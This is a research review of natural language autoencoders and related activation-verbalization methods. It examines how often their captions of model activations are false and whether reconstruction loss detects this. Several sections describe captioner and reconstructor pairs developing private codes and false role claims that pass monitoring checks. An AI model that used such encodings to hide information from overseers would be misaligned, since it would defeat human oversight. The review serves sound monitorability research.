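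Šekrst and Geld connect the argument to Gottlob Frege's 1892 distinction between the object an expression refers to and the way the expression presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first, as a caption for the Dallas prompt, hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase (a simplification, as they admit), both would get the same score. They also use Saul Kripke's example of a stick in Paris whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to without explaining what a metre is. A caption might similarly identify an activation without explaining it.

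These comparisons help explain why identifying something is different from explaining it. But they are incomplete, because "the Lone Star State" is a true description of Texas. For the argument to hold, false descriptions must also be able to work as labels, and the NLA loss shows that they can.

### Exchanging the captions

The following is a derivation from the loss, not a result from the literature. Let σ be a one-to-one code that replaces every possible caption z with another caption σ(z). Take any captioning model C and reconstructor R. Build a new captioning model C′ that writes σ(z) whenever C would have written z, and a new reconstructor R′ that reverses the code before doing what R did, so that $R'(z) = R(\sigma^{-1}(z))$. The loss of the new pair is

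$$\mathcal{L}(C', R') = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim C(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R'(\sigma(z))\|_2^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim C(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right] = \mathcal{L}(C, R)$$

The middle step holds because $R'(\sigma(z)) = R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = R(z)$. FVE doesn't change either, since it divides the loss by a quantity that depends only on the activations.

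Here is the same thing with four invented states:

| What the state does | Original caption | Caption after the exchange | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softens bad news | "softening bad news" | "choosing a rhyme" | 0.10 |
| Chooses a rhyme | "choosing a rhyme" | "recalling a capital" | 0.20 |
| Recalls a capital | "recalling a capital" | "closing a bracket" | 0.15 |
| Closes a bracket | "closing a bracket" | "softening bad news" | 0.15 |

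When the new reconstructor receives "choosing a rhyme", it outputs the vector that the old one output for "softening bad news". The exchange turns every caption from true to false, but the average error stays at 0.15. If the denominator of FVE is 0.6, FVE stays at 0.75.

A code could also leave the identifying claims alone and exchange only the role claims. If a caption is a pair (i, r), where i is the identifying part and r is the role part, the code turns it into (i, τ(r)), where τ is one-to-one. The loss again stays the same. A reader who compared the captions with the input text would find no errors, because only the role claims would be false, and those can't be checked against the text.

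*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* examines the same possibility using the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, a speaker observes a state and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both do well if the action suits the state. On Lewis's account, the signal means whatever the speaker and listener have settled on by convention. In an NLA, the convention develops between the captioning model and the reconstructor, without input from the human who later reads the captions.

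A formula from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, makes it clearer where the meaning of the words drops out. They assume that activations and reconstructions all have length 1, hold the captioning model fixed, and ask how small the average error for a caption z can be. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\,h \cdot u$, so the best the reconstructor can do is to point in the direction of the average activation:

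$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - u\|_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|_2$$

Here μ(z) is the average of the activations that receive the caption z. If these activations lie close together, their average has a length near 1 and the error is near 0. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel and the error is larger. With an ideal reconstructor, then, a caption's score depends on which activations receive it, and its meaning matters only insofar as it affects that grouping.

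Lek and colleagues use the formula to show that true and informative captions can also go unrewarded. If four equally common activations point north, south, east and west, the caption "east or west" rules out half of them. But the remaining two average to zero, so the best possible error is 2, the same as with no caption.

### What the warm start and the KL penalty rule out

The derivation shows that the loss gives a false code the same score as a true one, but not that training will find a false code. In a real NLA, the choice of code isn't random, because both halves begin as copies of a model that already reads English. When a copy reads the word "Texas", its activations presumably represent something about Texas, so the reconstructor has less to learn if the word keeps its usual meaning. The warm start strengthens the tendency to keep usual meanings by training both halves on the same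 ordinary summaries.

The KL penalty discourages large departures from the warm-started reference model. Because that model also receives the activation, it can assign a low probability to a fluent caption. For an activation from an apology, it would hardly ever write "choosing a rhyme". The penalty for the wholesale exchange in the table would therefore be large, even though all its captions are good English.

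The penalty protects much less against a false role claim that the warm-started reference model is likely to write. If that model is equally likely to write "softening bad news" and "apologising for its own mistake" for the same activation, the penalty favours neither, and if it is more likely to write the false one, the penalty favours that one. The reference model learned from Claude's guesses, so the warm start and the penalty both keep captions close to those guesses, whether or not the guesses are true.

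Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested what happens when the guesses are deliberately bad. They told Claude to write false statements related to each text, used these for the warm start, and then trained an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. After the warm start it had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a control NLA that began with ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap, to 0.68 against 0.70, although fewer than one in a hundred of the first NLA's claims were true of the text by the end. (Zhang and Turner call such claims "implausible" rather than false, because they can't exclude the possibility that a claim which is wrong about the text is right about the computation.)

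This is the closest anyone has come to exchanging captions in a working NLA, but it isn't a clean example, because Claude tended to get one thing right even when told to get everything wrong. For instance, one text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off after the words "flour or wheat". Claude's summary placed the origin of the craft in Portuguese fishing villages, but it correctly gave "wheat" as the final word. That correct detail may account for most of the reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which describes the end of the text, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67.

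Their other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. A sentence about Portuguese fishing villages could come to indicate a text about folk crafts. That would be a messier version of the code in the derivation. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, and it used only one fairly old model and a small training set. The result fits the identification argument under either explanation, because the reconstructor may be identifying the activation from a true detail among the false claims or from the false claims themselves.

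In a much simpler setting, false codes appear without anyone planting them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the correct description of every activation was known exactly. Standard training began with correct descriptions, but in all five runs the captioning model and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depends on. One code used a detail that the text had not yet revealed at the point where Dingeto recorded the activation. The caption could not have been reporting that detail, so the wording served only to pass information to the reconstructor.

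Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a separately trained reconstructor. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89 per cent of the claims in the affected positions influenced the reconstruction. With the new one, only 8 to 23 per cent did, while true claims kept their influence. These are toy texts, however, and it isn't obvious that a large NLA would behave the same way.

Tests on larger NLAs have found little sign of hidden codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased captions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. For one released NLA, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that rewording a caption harmed reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as much as replacing it with another activation's caption.

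Those results are evidence against codes that depend on particular phrasing, but weaker evidence against a code that depends on meaning. A French translation of "choosing a rhyme" has the same meaning, so if the reconstructor had learned to associate that idea with softened bad news, the translation would score about as well as the original. A separately trained reconstructor, as in Dingeto's experiment, is a better check, though it could share the error if its training used the same wrong guesses.

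### When a role claim changes the reconstruction

The limiting case assumed that a caption can include a role claim without affecting the reconstruction, but Zhang and Turner have evidence that training soon removes useless text. In another experiment, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's summaries. The warm-started model repeated the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it from all captions within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries instead, only 9 per cent of captions mentioned the city after 100 iterations, and 0.6 per cent after 200.

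Zhang and Turner attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens per caption. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that more informative words could use. By the same reasoning, a role claim that remains at the end of training probably helped the reconstructor, unless the KL penalty kept it in place. A defender of NLAs could take this as a reason to trust the claim.

Šekrst and Geld accept that role words can change the reconstructed activation. For instance, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a caption, the reconstructed activation shifted enough to alter the target model's behaviour. But Šekrst and Geld say that a word gets credit in reconstruction for where it moves the vector. This shows that the word picks out a region of activation space, but not that a state in that region plays the role the word names. In the reward experiment,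 getting evidence about that role required running the target model.

Suppose that adding "the model deciding to soften bad news" to a caption cuts the reconstruction error from 0.20 to 0.15. The activation might lie in that region because the model is about to deliver bad news gently, or because it has recognised its input as a rejection letter. The error falls by the same 0.05 in both cases, although the added words are true only in the first.

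The words that help reconstruction most may still usually be the true ones. Šekrst and Geld accept that this holds on average for claims about the input text, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But that experiment covered only claims about the input, and nobody has shown the same for role claims. Until someone does, a role claim's effect on the reconstruction is evidence that its words are associated with the activation, but only weak evidence that they describe what the activation does.

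### Captions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would not dispute much of this, since they concede that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. They recommend reading captions for recurring themes instead of relying on individual claims, and they use captions to form hypotheses that they check by other means, such as altering activations or searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the NLA paper does not treat reconstruction as proof that a caption is faithful. They are more critical of how others present the captions. Anthropic's announcement described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and press coverage later reported that it revealed what models really think.

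Despite the identification argument, researchers can still use captions to choose what to test next, because a false one wastes an experiment but doesn't mislead anyone for long. The argument matters for how much to believe a caption before the experiment, where a higher FVE helps less than it might seem to. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 gives a researcher better grounds than one with 0.6 for thinking that its captions pick out the right activations, but not correspondingly better grounds for believing that a state which fires on "sorry" is there to soften bad news.

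## How often captions are false and whether reconstruction detects it

The identification argument shows that a false caption can still reconstruct its activation well. How often real captions are false has to be measured, and researchers have mostly done this for claims about the input text, because they can check those claims against the text.

### Checking captions against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the checkable claims in each caption, judged whether the text supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were. Some claims described a theme (the content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty), some named an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong), and others gave a detail such as an alleged quotation. Haiku generally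 judged claims reliably but sometimes put them in the wrong category.

Captions were right about themes much more often than about specifics. Zhang and Turner, who compare these results with their own, report that 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent for entities and 24 per cent for details. A caption that places a text in the Joseon dynasty is therefore probably right, but one that names a particular king is probably wrong. The false claims were usually close to the truth. One caption said that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", when it was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that source.

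Chalnev saw the same pattern in captions of activations from Qwen3-8B. In one word problem, a girl called Alice gives apples to Bob. The caption for the word "She" kept the structure of the situation but changed the details, describing a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Overall, Chalnev thought the captions were usually guesses about the surrounding text, not good descriptions of the activation.

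Some of these errors happened even though the activation contained information about the correct answer. Chalnev gave the model problems such as "4 * 7 =" and captioned the activation just before the answer. On 50 problems with two-digit answers, no caption contained the correct number, and most contained a common one such as 5, 10 or 12. A linear probe at the same position recovered the first digit of the answer every time.

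Anthropic's open NLAs do worse than the one for Opus 4.6. Lek and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash split the open NLAs' captions into single claims and label each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. Zhang and Turner used Claude Opus 4.8 to score the claims of an NLA they had trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic's version used.

| Target model | Judge | Claims the judge accepted |
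|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% of themes, 28% of entities, 24% of details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Turner's NLA | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released NLA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released NLA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released NLA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released NLA | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.6% |

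The rows aren't strictly comparable. Zhang and Turner told their judge to give partial credit generously and to skip anything it couldn't determine. Lek and colleagues count a claim against the caption if the text neither states nor implies it, so a correct guess about what comes next could count as a failure. When they retrained the Qwen NLA themselves, their judge accepted 16.3 per cent of its claims, so the two similar Qwen figures may not be the close replication they appear to be. Every judge was a language model. Still, most claims fail for all the open models under either way of counting.

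The same captions contain a lot of usable information. When DeepSeek was given only a caption and ten candidate continuations, it picked the text's true continuation at least 96 per cent of the time for every released NLA. The theme, the style and the last few words are probably enough to choose correctly, and a caption can be right about all three even if the names in it are made up.

### What training does to the error rate

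Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims from their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had looked for a decline because training on reconstruction might reduce false claims, which should help the reconstructor less than true ones. They also take the flat rate as a sign that the reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

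In the open models, false claims became more common during training. Zhang and Turner tested their control NLA, which had an ordinary warm start, on 1,000 new texts at several points in training. Opus 4.8 rated 21 per cent of its claims plausible after the warm start but only 7.6 per cent at the end of training, although FVE had risen. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and also found that false and unsupported claims became more common, by up to 11 percentage points. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and their "confabulation index", but half of that index's weight is for writing defects, so the correlations don't describe false claims alone.

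Nobody has established why the Claude NLAs differ. Their target models are far more capable, their captions are longer, and their judges and training set-ups are different. The increase in the open models may occur because captions become more specific during training, and specific claims are more often false. Lek and colleagues have some evidence that captions become more specific. They compared each text's caption with the caption of a closely related text that had a different answer to some question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the judge gave the correct answer roughly two to three times as much probability with the right caption as with the wrong one. A few hundred updates later, it gave the correct answer roughly three to eleven times as much.

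Zhang and Turner warm-started their other NLA on deliberately false summaries, and it ended with nearly the same FVE as the control. Training raised its share of plausible claims from 0.08 per cent to only 0.7 per cent, and the control's claims were still about eleven times as likely to be plausible.

The captions help explain this. One test text recommended a set on a squat machine followed by a manual exercise, and broke off at "exer", partway through "exercise". The control NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other NLA described a book about exercise. Most details in both captions were invented, but both had roughly the right theme and correctly gave "exer" as the end of the text.

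Captions from the open NLAs usually have three paragraphs, the last of which covers the final token. Zhang and Turner cite an earlier test in which removing the first two paragraphs barely affected the reconstruction error, but removing the last one increased it sharply. Their own run on last paragraphs alone also had a high FVE. An NLA can apparently get most of its score by correctly describing how the text ends, almost regardless of what the other two paragraphs contain, although false claims that vary with the text may also help.

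An informal follow-up trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing them. The captioning model did this badly, mostly inventing passages on a similar subject, but the FVE still reached 0.67 after reinforcement learning. Given a text about paleo recipes, it made up a passage about a paleo cookbook that correctly ended on "macaron". This was a quick experiment that nobody has examined closely, but it suggests that the reconstructor can work about equally well from quite different kinds of inaccurate text.

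Training removed uninformative statements, whether or not they were false. In the Carthage experiments, it removed almost everything that Zhang and Turner had planted. By the end, only 2 captions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and one of those was about a graduation from Carthage College. The falsehoods taught by the false summaries survived, which seems to conflict with this result, but those summaries varied with the text, unlike the Carthage sentence.

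Zhang and Turner tested only one small model, and their best NLA made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, even though it had a higher FVE (0.70 against 0.61). FVE is therefore not a reliable way to rank NLAs for different models by how truthful they are. The comparison doesn't show that a lower FVE is better, because FVE doesn't measure quite the same thing for different target models.

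### Changing what the reconstruction rewards

If the ordinary reward is partly responsible for false claims, a different one might produce fewer. Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward captions such as "east or west" in their four-directions example, which get no reward under the ordinary loss. Its reconstructor receives the caption and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to recover the original activation.

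Suppose the true activation points east and the noisy copy points about halfway between north and east. Without a caption, the reconstructor's best estimate is somewhere between the two. The caption "east or west" rules out north, so the estimate moves towards east and the caption's reward rises. The reward sums this improvement over many noise levels.

On all three models, Flow-NLA captions were about as useful for answering questions as ordinary ones, and fewer of their claims were unsupported or contradicted.

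| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

This is a real improvement, but well over half of the claims still fail. The reward still concerns only the activation, and Lek and colleagues say that it may continue to favour unsupported wording and doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the model's mechanism.

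### Deleting and altering claims

The reconstructor might help a reader find false claims in a caption, even if reconstruction training doesn't prevent them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from captions one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. The error rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the text than unrelated ones. Both results hold on average but are noisy for individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

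Deleting a false claim can also remove correct information. If a caption wrongly says that a text mentions King Jungjong, deleting the claim removes both the wrong name and a correct hint that the text is about Korean history. Reconstruction error may then rise because the hint is gone. This would explain why false claims that are close to the text's subject help reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

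Replacing a claim with a false alternative of the same type is a cleaner test, because the hint stays. Dingeto did this for 1,517 specific claims in captions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and counted the reconstruction as depending on a claim if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. Only 2.1 per cent of the claims met the middle threshold, and 4.2 per cent met the most generous one. The captions as a whole reconstructed well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

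These percentages are lower bounds. In a control, the reconstruction method detected a topic that was definitely in the activation only 28 per cent of the time, so it must miss many claims that matter. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of the specific claims would not affect the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the captions changed the score little, while masking their content words made it collapse. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input and not its particular facts.

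Dingeto argues that the particulars matter so little because the activation mostly doesn't contain them. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. If an activation represents "a Korean king" but not which one, no Korean king's name fits it better than any other. The captioning model has to write something, its warm start taught it to write in specifics, and a wrong name doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

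Missing information can't explain every false detail, as Chalnev's arithmetic problems already suggest. In Dingeto's template stories and marketplace scenes, probes could recover some details 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the captions gave them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent. A reader therefore can't tell from a false detail whether the activation lacked the information or the captioning model failed to report it.

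Dingeto also tried to fix the problem by rewarding captions whose claims the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but the captions did no better on the separate test of individual claims. The captioning model had mostly learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Telling a caption from a near copy

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the same issue by comparing pairs of captions. For each of 40 conversations, it paired the conversation's own caption with each of eight captions from other conversations and measured which caption's reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The reconstruction from the conversation's own caption was closer in all 320 comparisons.

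For the harder version, another model changed a single claim in each caption, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and kept at least 96 per cent of the wording. A judge then confirmed that the meaning had changed, which left 35 cases for the main result. The original caption came closer to the activation 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Because the comparison used the real activation, which a human reader of captions would not have in any usable form, the paper treats the figure as an upper limit on how well a person could do.

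A weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the original caption is true and the altered one false. It used the released open NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B, and by Lek and colleagues' count, about 93 per cent of that NLA's claims are unsupported or contradicted. In many of the 35 pairs, both versions of the claim may have been false, leaving the reconstructor no correct choice. The result is good evidence that reconstruction hardly responds to a change in one claim, but weaker evidence about how it responds to a claim known to be true.

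Dingeto avoids this problem in a test on the small model Pythia-160M, where one can check the text to see whether a word appeared. The test replaces a true word in a caption with the false word that gives the best reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that a false word would otherwise receive, so anyone relying on the score to catch deliberate falsehoods would miss most of them.

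A probe that reads the activation directly did no better than chance on the ordinary model, ranking true words above these chosen false ones 51 per cent of the time. Dingeto then trained the target model to keep certain words easy to read from its activations, and the figure rose to 95 per cent. This check is effective, but it covers only words chosen in advance and requires changing the model that researchers wanted to study.

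### Hidden codes, SAE features and writing quality

False claims could also come from a hidden code, although paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the captions barely lowered FVE in the Claude NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried two harsher changes, condensing the caption to two or three sentences and making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Both lowered FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training.

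They say that a loss is to be expected, since both changes remove information, and that it isn't clear evidence of a code. That seems right, but the second change removes claims that contradict each other. If this makes reconstruction worse, some of the useful information may be in statements that can't all be true.

One caption that Lek and colleagues quote may show how false statements can help reconstruction. The source text gives performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The caption calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell, then calls him Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong and they contradict each other. But "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look something like "Grizzell", and a reconstructor could conceivably get closer to the right activation from several bad attempts than from one. Nobody has tested this on the example. Editing the caption to keep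 only one name would remove whatever help the others gave.

The writing also gets worse as training goes on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it declined steadily in the Claude NLAs, which doesn't surprise them because nothing rewards good prose. Lek and colleagues counted unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition, and found about two such defects per caption in the released NLAs. Ordinary training added between 0.71 and 1.00 defects per caption, and Flow-NLA added between 0.23 and 0.32. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an NLA trained for long enough would probably end up writing in a hidden code, although they haven't seen this in their runs.

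More encouragingly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that captions agree strongly with SAE features, which come from a separate method that uses no captioning model. This makes it unlikely that the captions are entirely made up. But the researchers note that captions are often more specific than the features, which tend to capture broad concepts. A feature for Korean history would support a caption about the Joseon dynasty whether or not the caption named the right king. Agreement with SAE features is therefore better evidence for a caption's themes, which were already its most reliable part, than for its details.

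### Claims that recur across tokens

The most practical check is to see whether a claim recurs across captions of nearby tokens, which requires neither the reconstructor nor an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues captioned the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final caption also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, which supports their advice to read captions for recurring themes.

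This should work because the captioning model samples its words partly at random. If the activations don't determine which king the text mentions, the captions may name one king at one token and another at the next. A claim that the activations do support should appear repeatedly.

However, the captions aren't independent of one another. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information about the earlier text, and the same model captions all of them. If that model tends to add a certain claim to a certain kind of text, the claim will recur whether or not it's true. The Carthage sentence is an extreme case, since it appeared in every caption after the warm start and would have passed any test of recurrence. Further training removed it, but a false claim that reliably went with one kind of text would be useful to the reconstructor, so it might recur and survive training.

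### Confident answers from activation oracles

Activation oracles don't have a reconstructor, so even this weak check isn't available for their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles from their NLAs and found that these oracles also made things up confidently. In one test, the researchers asked an oracle why the target model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks the way it did. The oracle replied with an unrelated story about a brand name that users had chosen because it was easy to remember.

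The answers also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Scores rose or fell by as much as 10 per cent when they replaced, for example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The second question suggests an answer, so a "yes" from the oracle may reflect either ethical concern in the activation or just the plausibility of the suggestion. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find an oracle's fabrications harder to recognize than those of an NLA, which receives no question that could suggest an answer.

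They caution that their oracles had minimal training on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. The effect may differ in size for oracles with broader training, though earlier work had noted the same two failures.

### Claims that the text cannot settle

All the error rates above come from claims that a reader could check without a caption. Captions are interesting for their claims about the model, such as what it is planning, why it gave an answer, or what role an activation plays. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results on confabulation don't cover such claims, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* states the same limit for its experiment.

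The error rate for claims about the text does not necessarily apply to claims about the model, which may be more reliable. Many false claims about the text may be false because the activation no longer contains the name or quotation in question. An activation that has lost a king's name may still contain what the model is about to do with the sentence. Claims about the model can also be broad, like claims about themes, and broad claims are more often true.

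There is at least as good a case that claims about computation are less reliable than claims about the text. The captioning model learned to describe texts from warm-start summaries that were mostly correct, but it learned to describe computation from Claude's guesses. Reconstruction training did not make even the claims about the text more accurate.

The usual rules of thumb are also untested on claims about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims about the text with the text itself and found that themes and recurring claims are more often true. Claims about the model have no equivalent reference, so nobody knows whether the recurring ones tend to be true or just reflect the captioning model's habits. The deletion test is untested on these claims for the same reason.

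Suppose ten neighbouring captions all describe the model as "deciding to soften bad news". Based on the evidence from checkable claims, a reader can be fairly confident that the passage involves bad news and somewhat confident that it involves a gentle tone. The repetition of "deciding" in all ten captions doesn't show that the model is deciding anything, because the false detail about Carthage was also repeated across captions.

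## Whether a caption reports on the model, its input or the captioning model

A caption can be correct and still reveal nothing about the target model. For example, if a captioning model outputs "Austin" for an activation from the Dallas prompt, the answer may have come from information about state capitals stored in its own weights, as can happen with Patchscopes.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigate this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (They are not the Li and colleagues who train captioning models on patching effects.) They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. "Austin" isn't privileged, because anyone can get it by running the prompt. A word that a model won't reveal under any prompt would be privileged if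 someone could recover it from the model's activations.

A correct caption that contains no privileged information could come from the input text, which the captioning model may be able to recover from the activation, or from the captioning model's own knowledge. Often it comes from both, with the captioning model recovering the subject of the text from the activation and then adding a fact about that subject from its own weights.

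### Captions that the input text could explain

Earlier work tested captioning methods on simple facts, in a task called feature extraction. The target model reads a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the captioning model has to use the activations to name a related object, such as the country's currency, the dollar. Li and colleagues ran six categories of these questions, including currencies, athletes' sports and the companies behind products. They then put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that received the text but no activations.

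| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model trained on the LatentQA data | Activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Each score is the share of answers that contain the right object within the first 20 tokens, averaged over the six categories. The captioning model and the target were the same kind of model throughout. If the captions had drawn on information available only from the target's internal states, they should have scored higher than the ordinary model, but overall they didn't.

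This result shows more about the test than about the captions. The trained captioning model never received the text, so it must have gotten a good deal of information from the activations. But the test can't distinguish an activation that contains "dollar" from one that contains only "United States", because the captioning model can infer "dollar" from "United States" on its own.

Results also varied by task. With Llama, the trained captioning model did better than the ordinary one on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Even the trained model's wins are hard to interpret, because the ordinary model tends to write long replies and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens. Patchscopes was also unstable, and its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same test in sequence instead of in parallel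 on several processors.

Next they checked whether an activation contains enough of the text for this explanation to work. They trained a separate model to reproduce texts from Llama's activations, using 8.8 million passages unrelated to the test. The model recovered new texts almost word for word when given the activations from every position. When given only one activation, it usually kept the sentence structure but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

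Li and colleagues then gave the recovered texts to an ordinary Llama along with the questions. Given texts recovered from all the activations, Llama averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as the captioning model. The inversion model was trained only to reproduce text exactly, so its output was unlikely to include anything the target had inferred. The captioning model could therefore have achieved its whole score by recovering the text and answering from that, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

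With a single activation, answers based on the recovered texts averaged about 0.31 at best, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. However, Patchscopes had many attempts at each question. Following earlier practice, Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each of the captioning model's 32 layers in turn and accepted a correct answer from any of them. With one layer to read from and one to insert at, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

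### Recovering the text on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make a captioning method out of the same two steps. An inverter rebuilds the source text from the activation at the last token, without receiving any question. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. (By "faithful" they mean true to the source text, which is a different matter from whether a caption is right about an activation's role.)

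The inverter first learns to reproduce texts. It then writes eight candidate reconstructions for each activation, and the researchers score these by how well they preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers. Further training teaches the inverter to prefer the better candidates. On texts of up to 64 tokens, this training raised the overall score to 0.62 for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On the same texts, an activation oracle scored 0.42 and a captioning model trained on the LatentQA data scored 0.48.

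The inverter in that comparison was Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from a different family. It extracted more from Llama's activations than captioning models built from Llama itself did. Li and colleagues had much less success with a model from another family. When they trained Ministral to caption Llama's activations, it got no more than 20 per cent right in any category.

All of these answers were graded against the source text, so a captioning model that reported something the target had inferred would not have scored higher unless the text also supported it. The study is therefore strong evidence that captions can draw on the input, but it provides no evidence about whether they report anything the target adds to that input.

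The two-step design makes it easier to find the source of a wrong answer, because a researcher can check whether the information was missing from the rebuilt text or the answering model mishandled it. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, which were unlike its training texts. Captioning models trained on questions made up the patient's name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the two-step method. The best question-trained model gave the real name in only 9 per cent of cases and the two-step method in 3 per cent, so the two-step method's advantage was mostly that it left names out.

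They also measured how well a model does with no text and no activation. It gave the patient's sex correctly 70 per cent of the time, the same as the final version of the two-step method. That method's score is therefore not evidence that the rebuilt text conveyed anything about the patient's sex, since guessing did as well.

### Facts that only the target model had learned

To separate the sources, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model knew and the captioning model did not. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then trained the target model on these texts, which the captioning model never received.

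In the test, the target reads "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the captioning model completes a phrase such as "The country of origin for". The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the ordinary one, the attributes suit the name. The shuffled version reassigns them at random, and the fantasy version replaces both names and attributes with invented words. The scores for country show the general pattern:

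| Version | Example | Ordinary model with text only | Patchscopes | Trained captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz comes from France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ordinary model, which had never encountered these people, got 36 per cent right from their names alone, so the captioning model's 0.72 on the ordinary version is less impressive than it looks. On the shuffled version, the captioning model almost never gave the country that the target had learned. When Li and colleagues regraded those answers against the countries in the ordinary version, 94 per cent were correct. For example, the captioning model answered "Pakistan" for a Mohammad Aziz who, according to what the target had learned, was from France.

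They conclude that the captioning model relied on its own associations. This is probably right, but the target is also a Llama model and presumably has the same associations from its original training. The target's activation for "Mohammad Aziz" might still represent Pakistan more strongly than France, the association it learned later. If so, "Pakistan" would be an accurate report.

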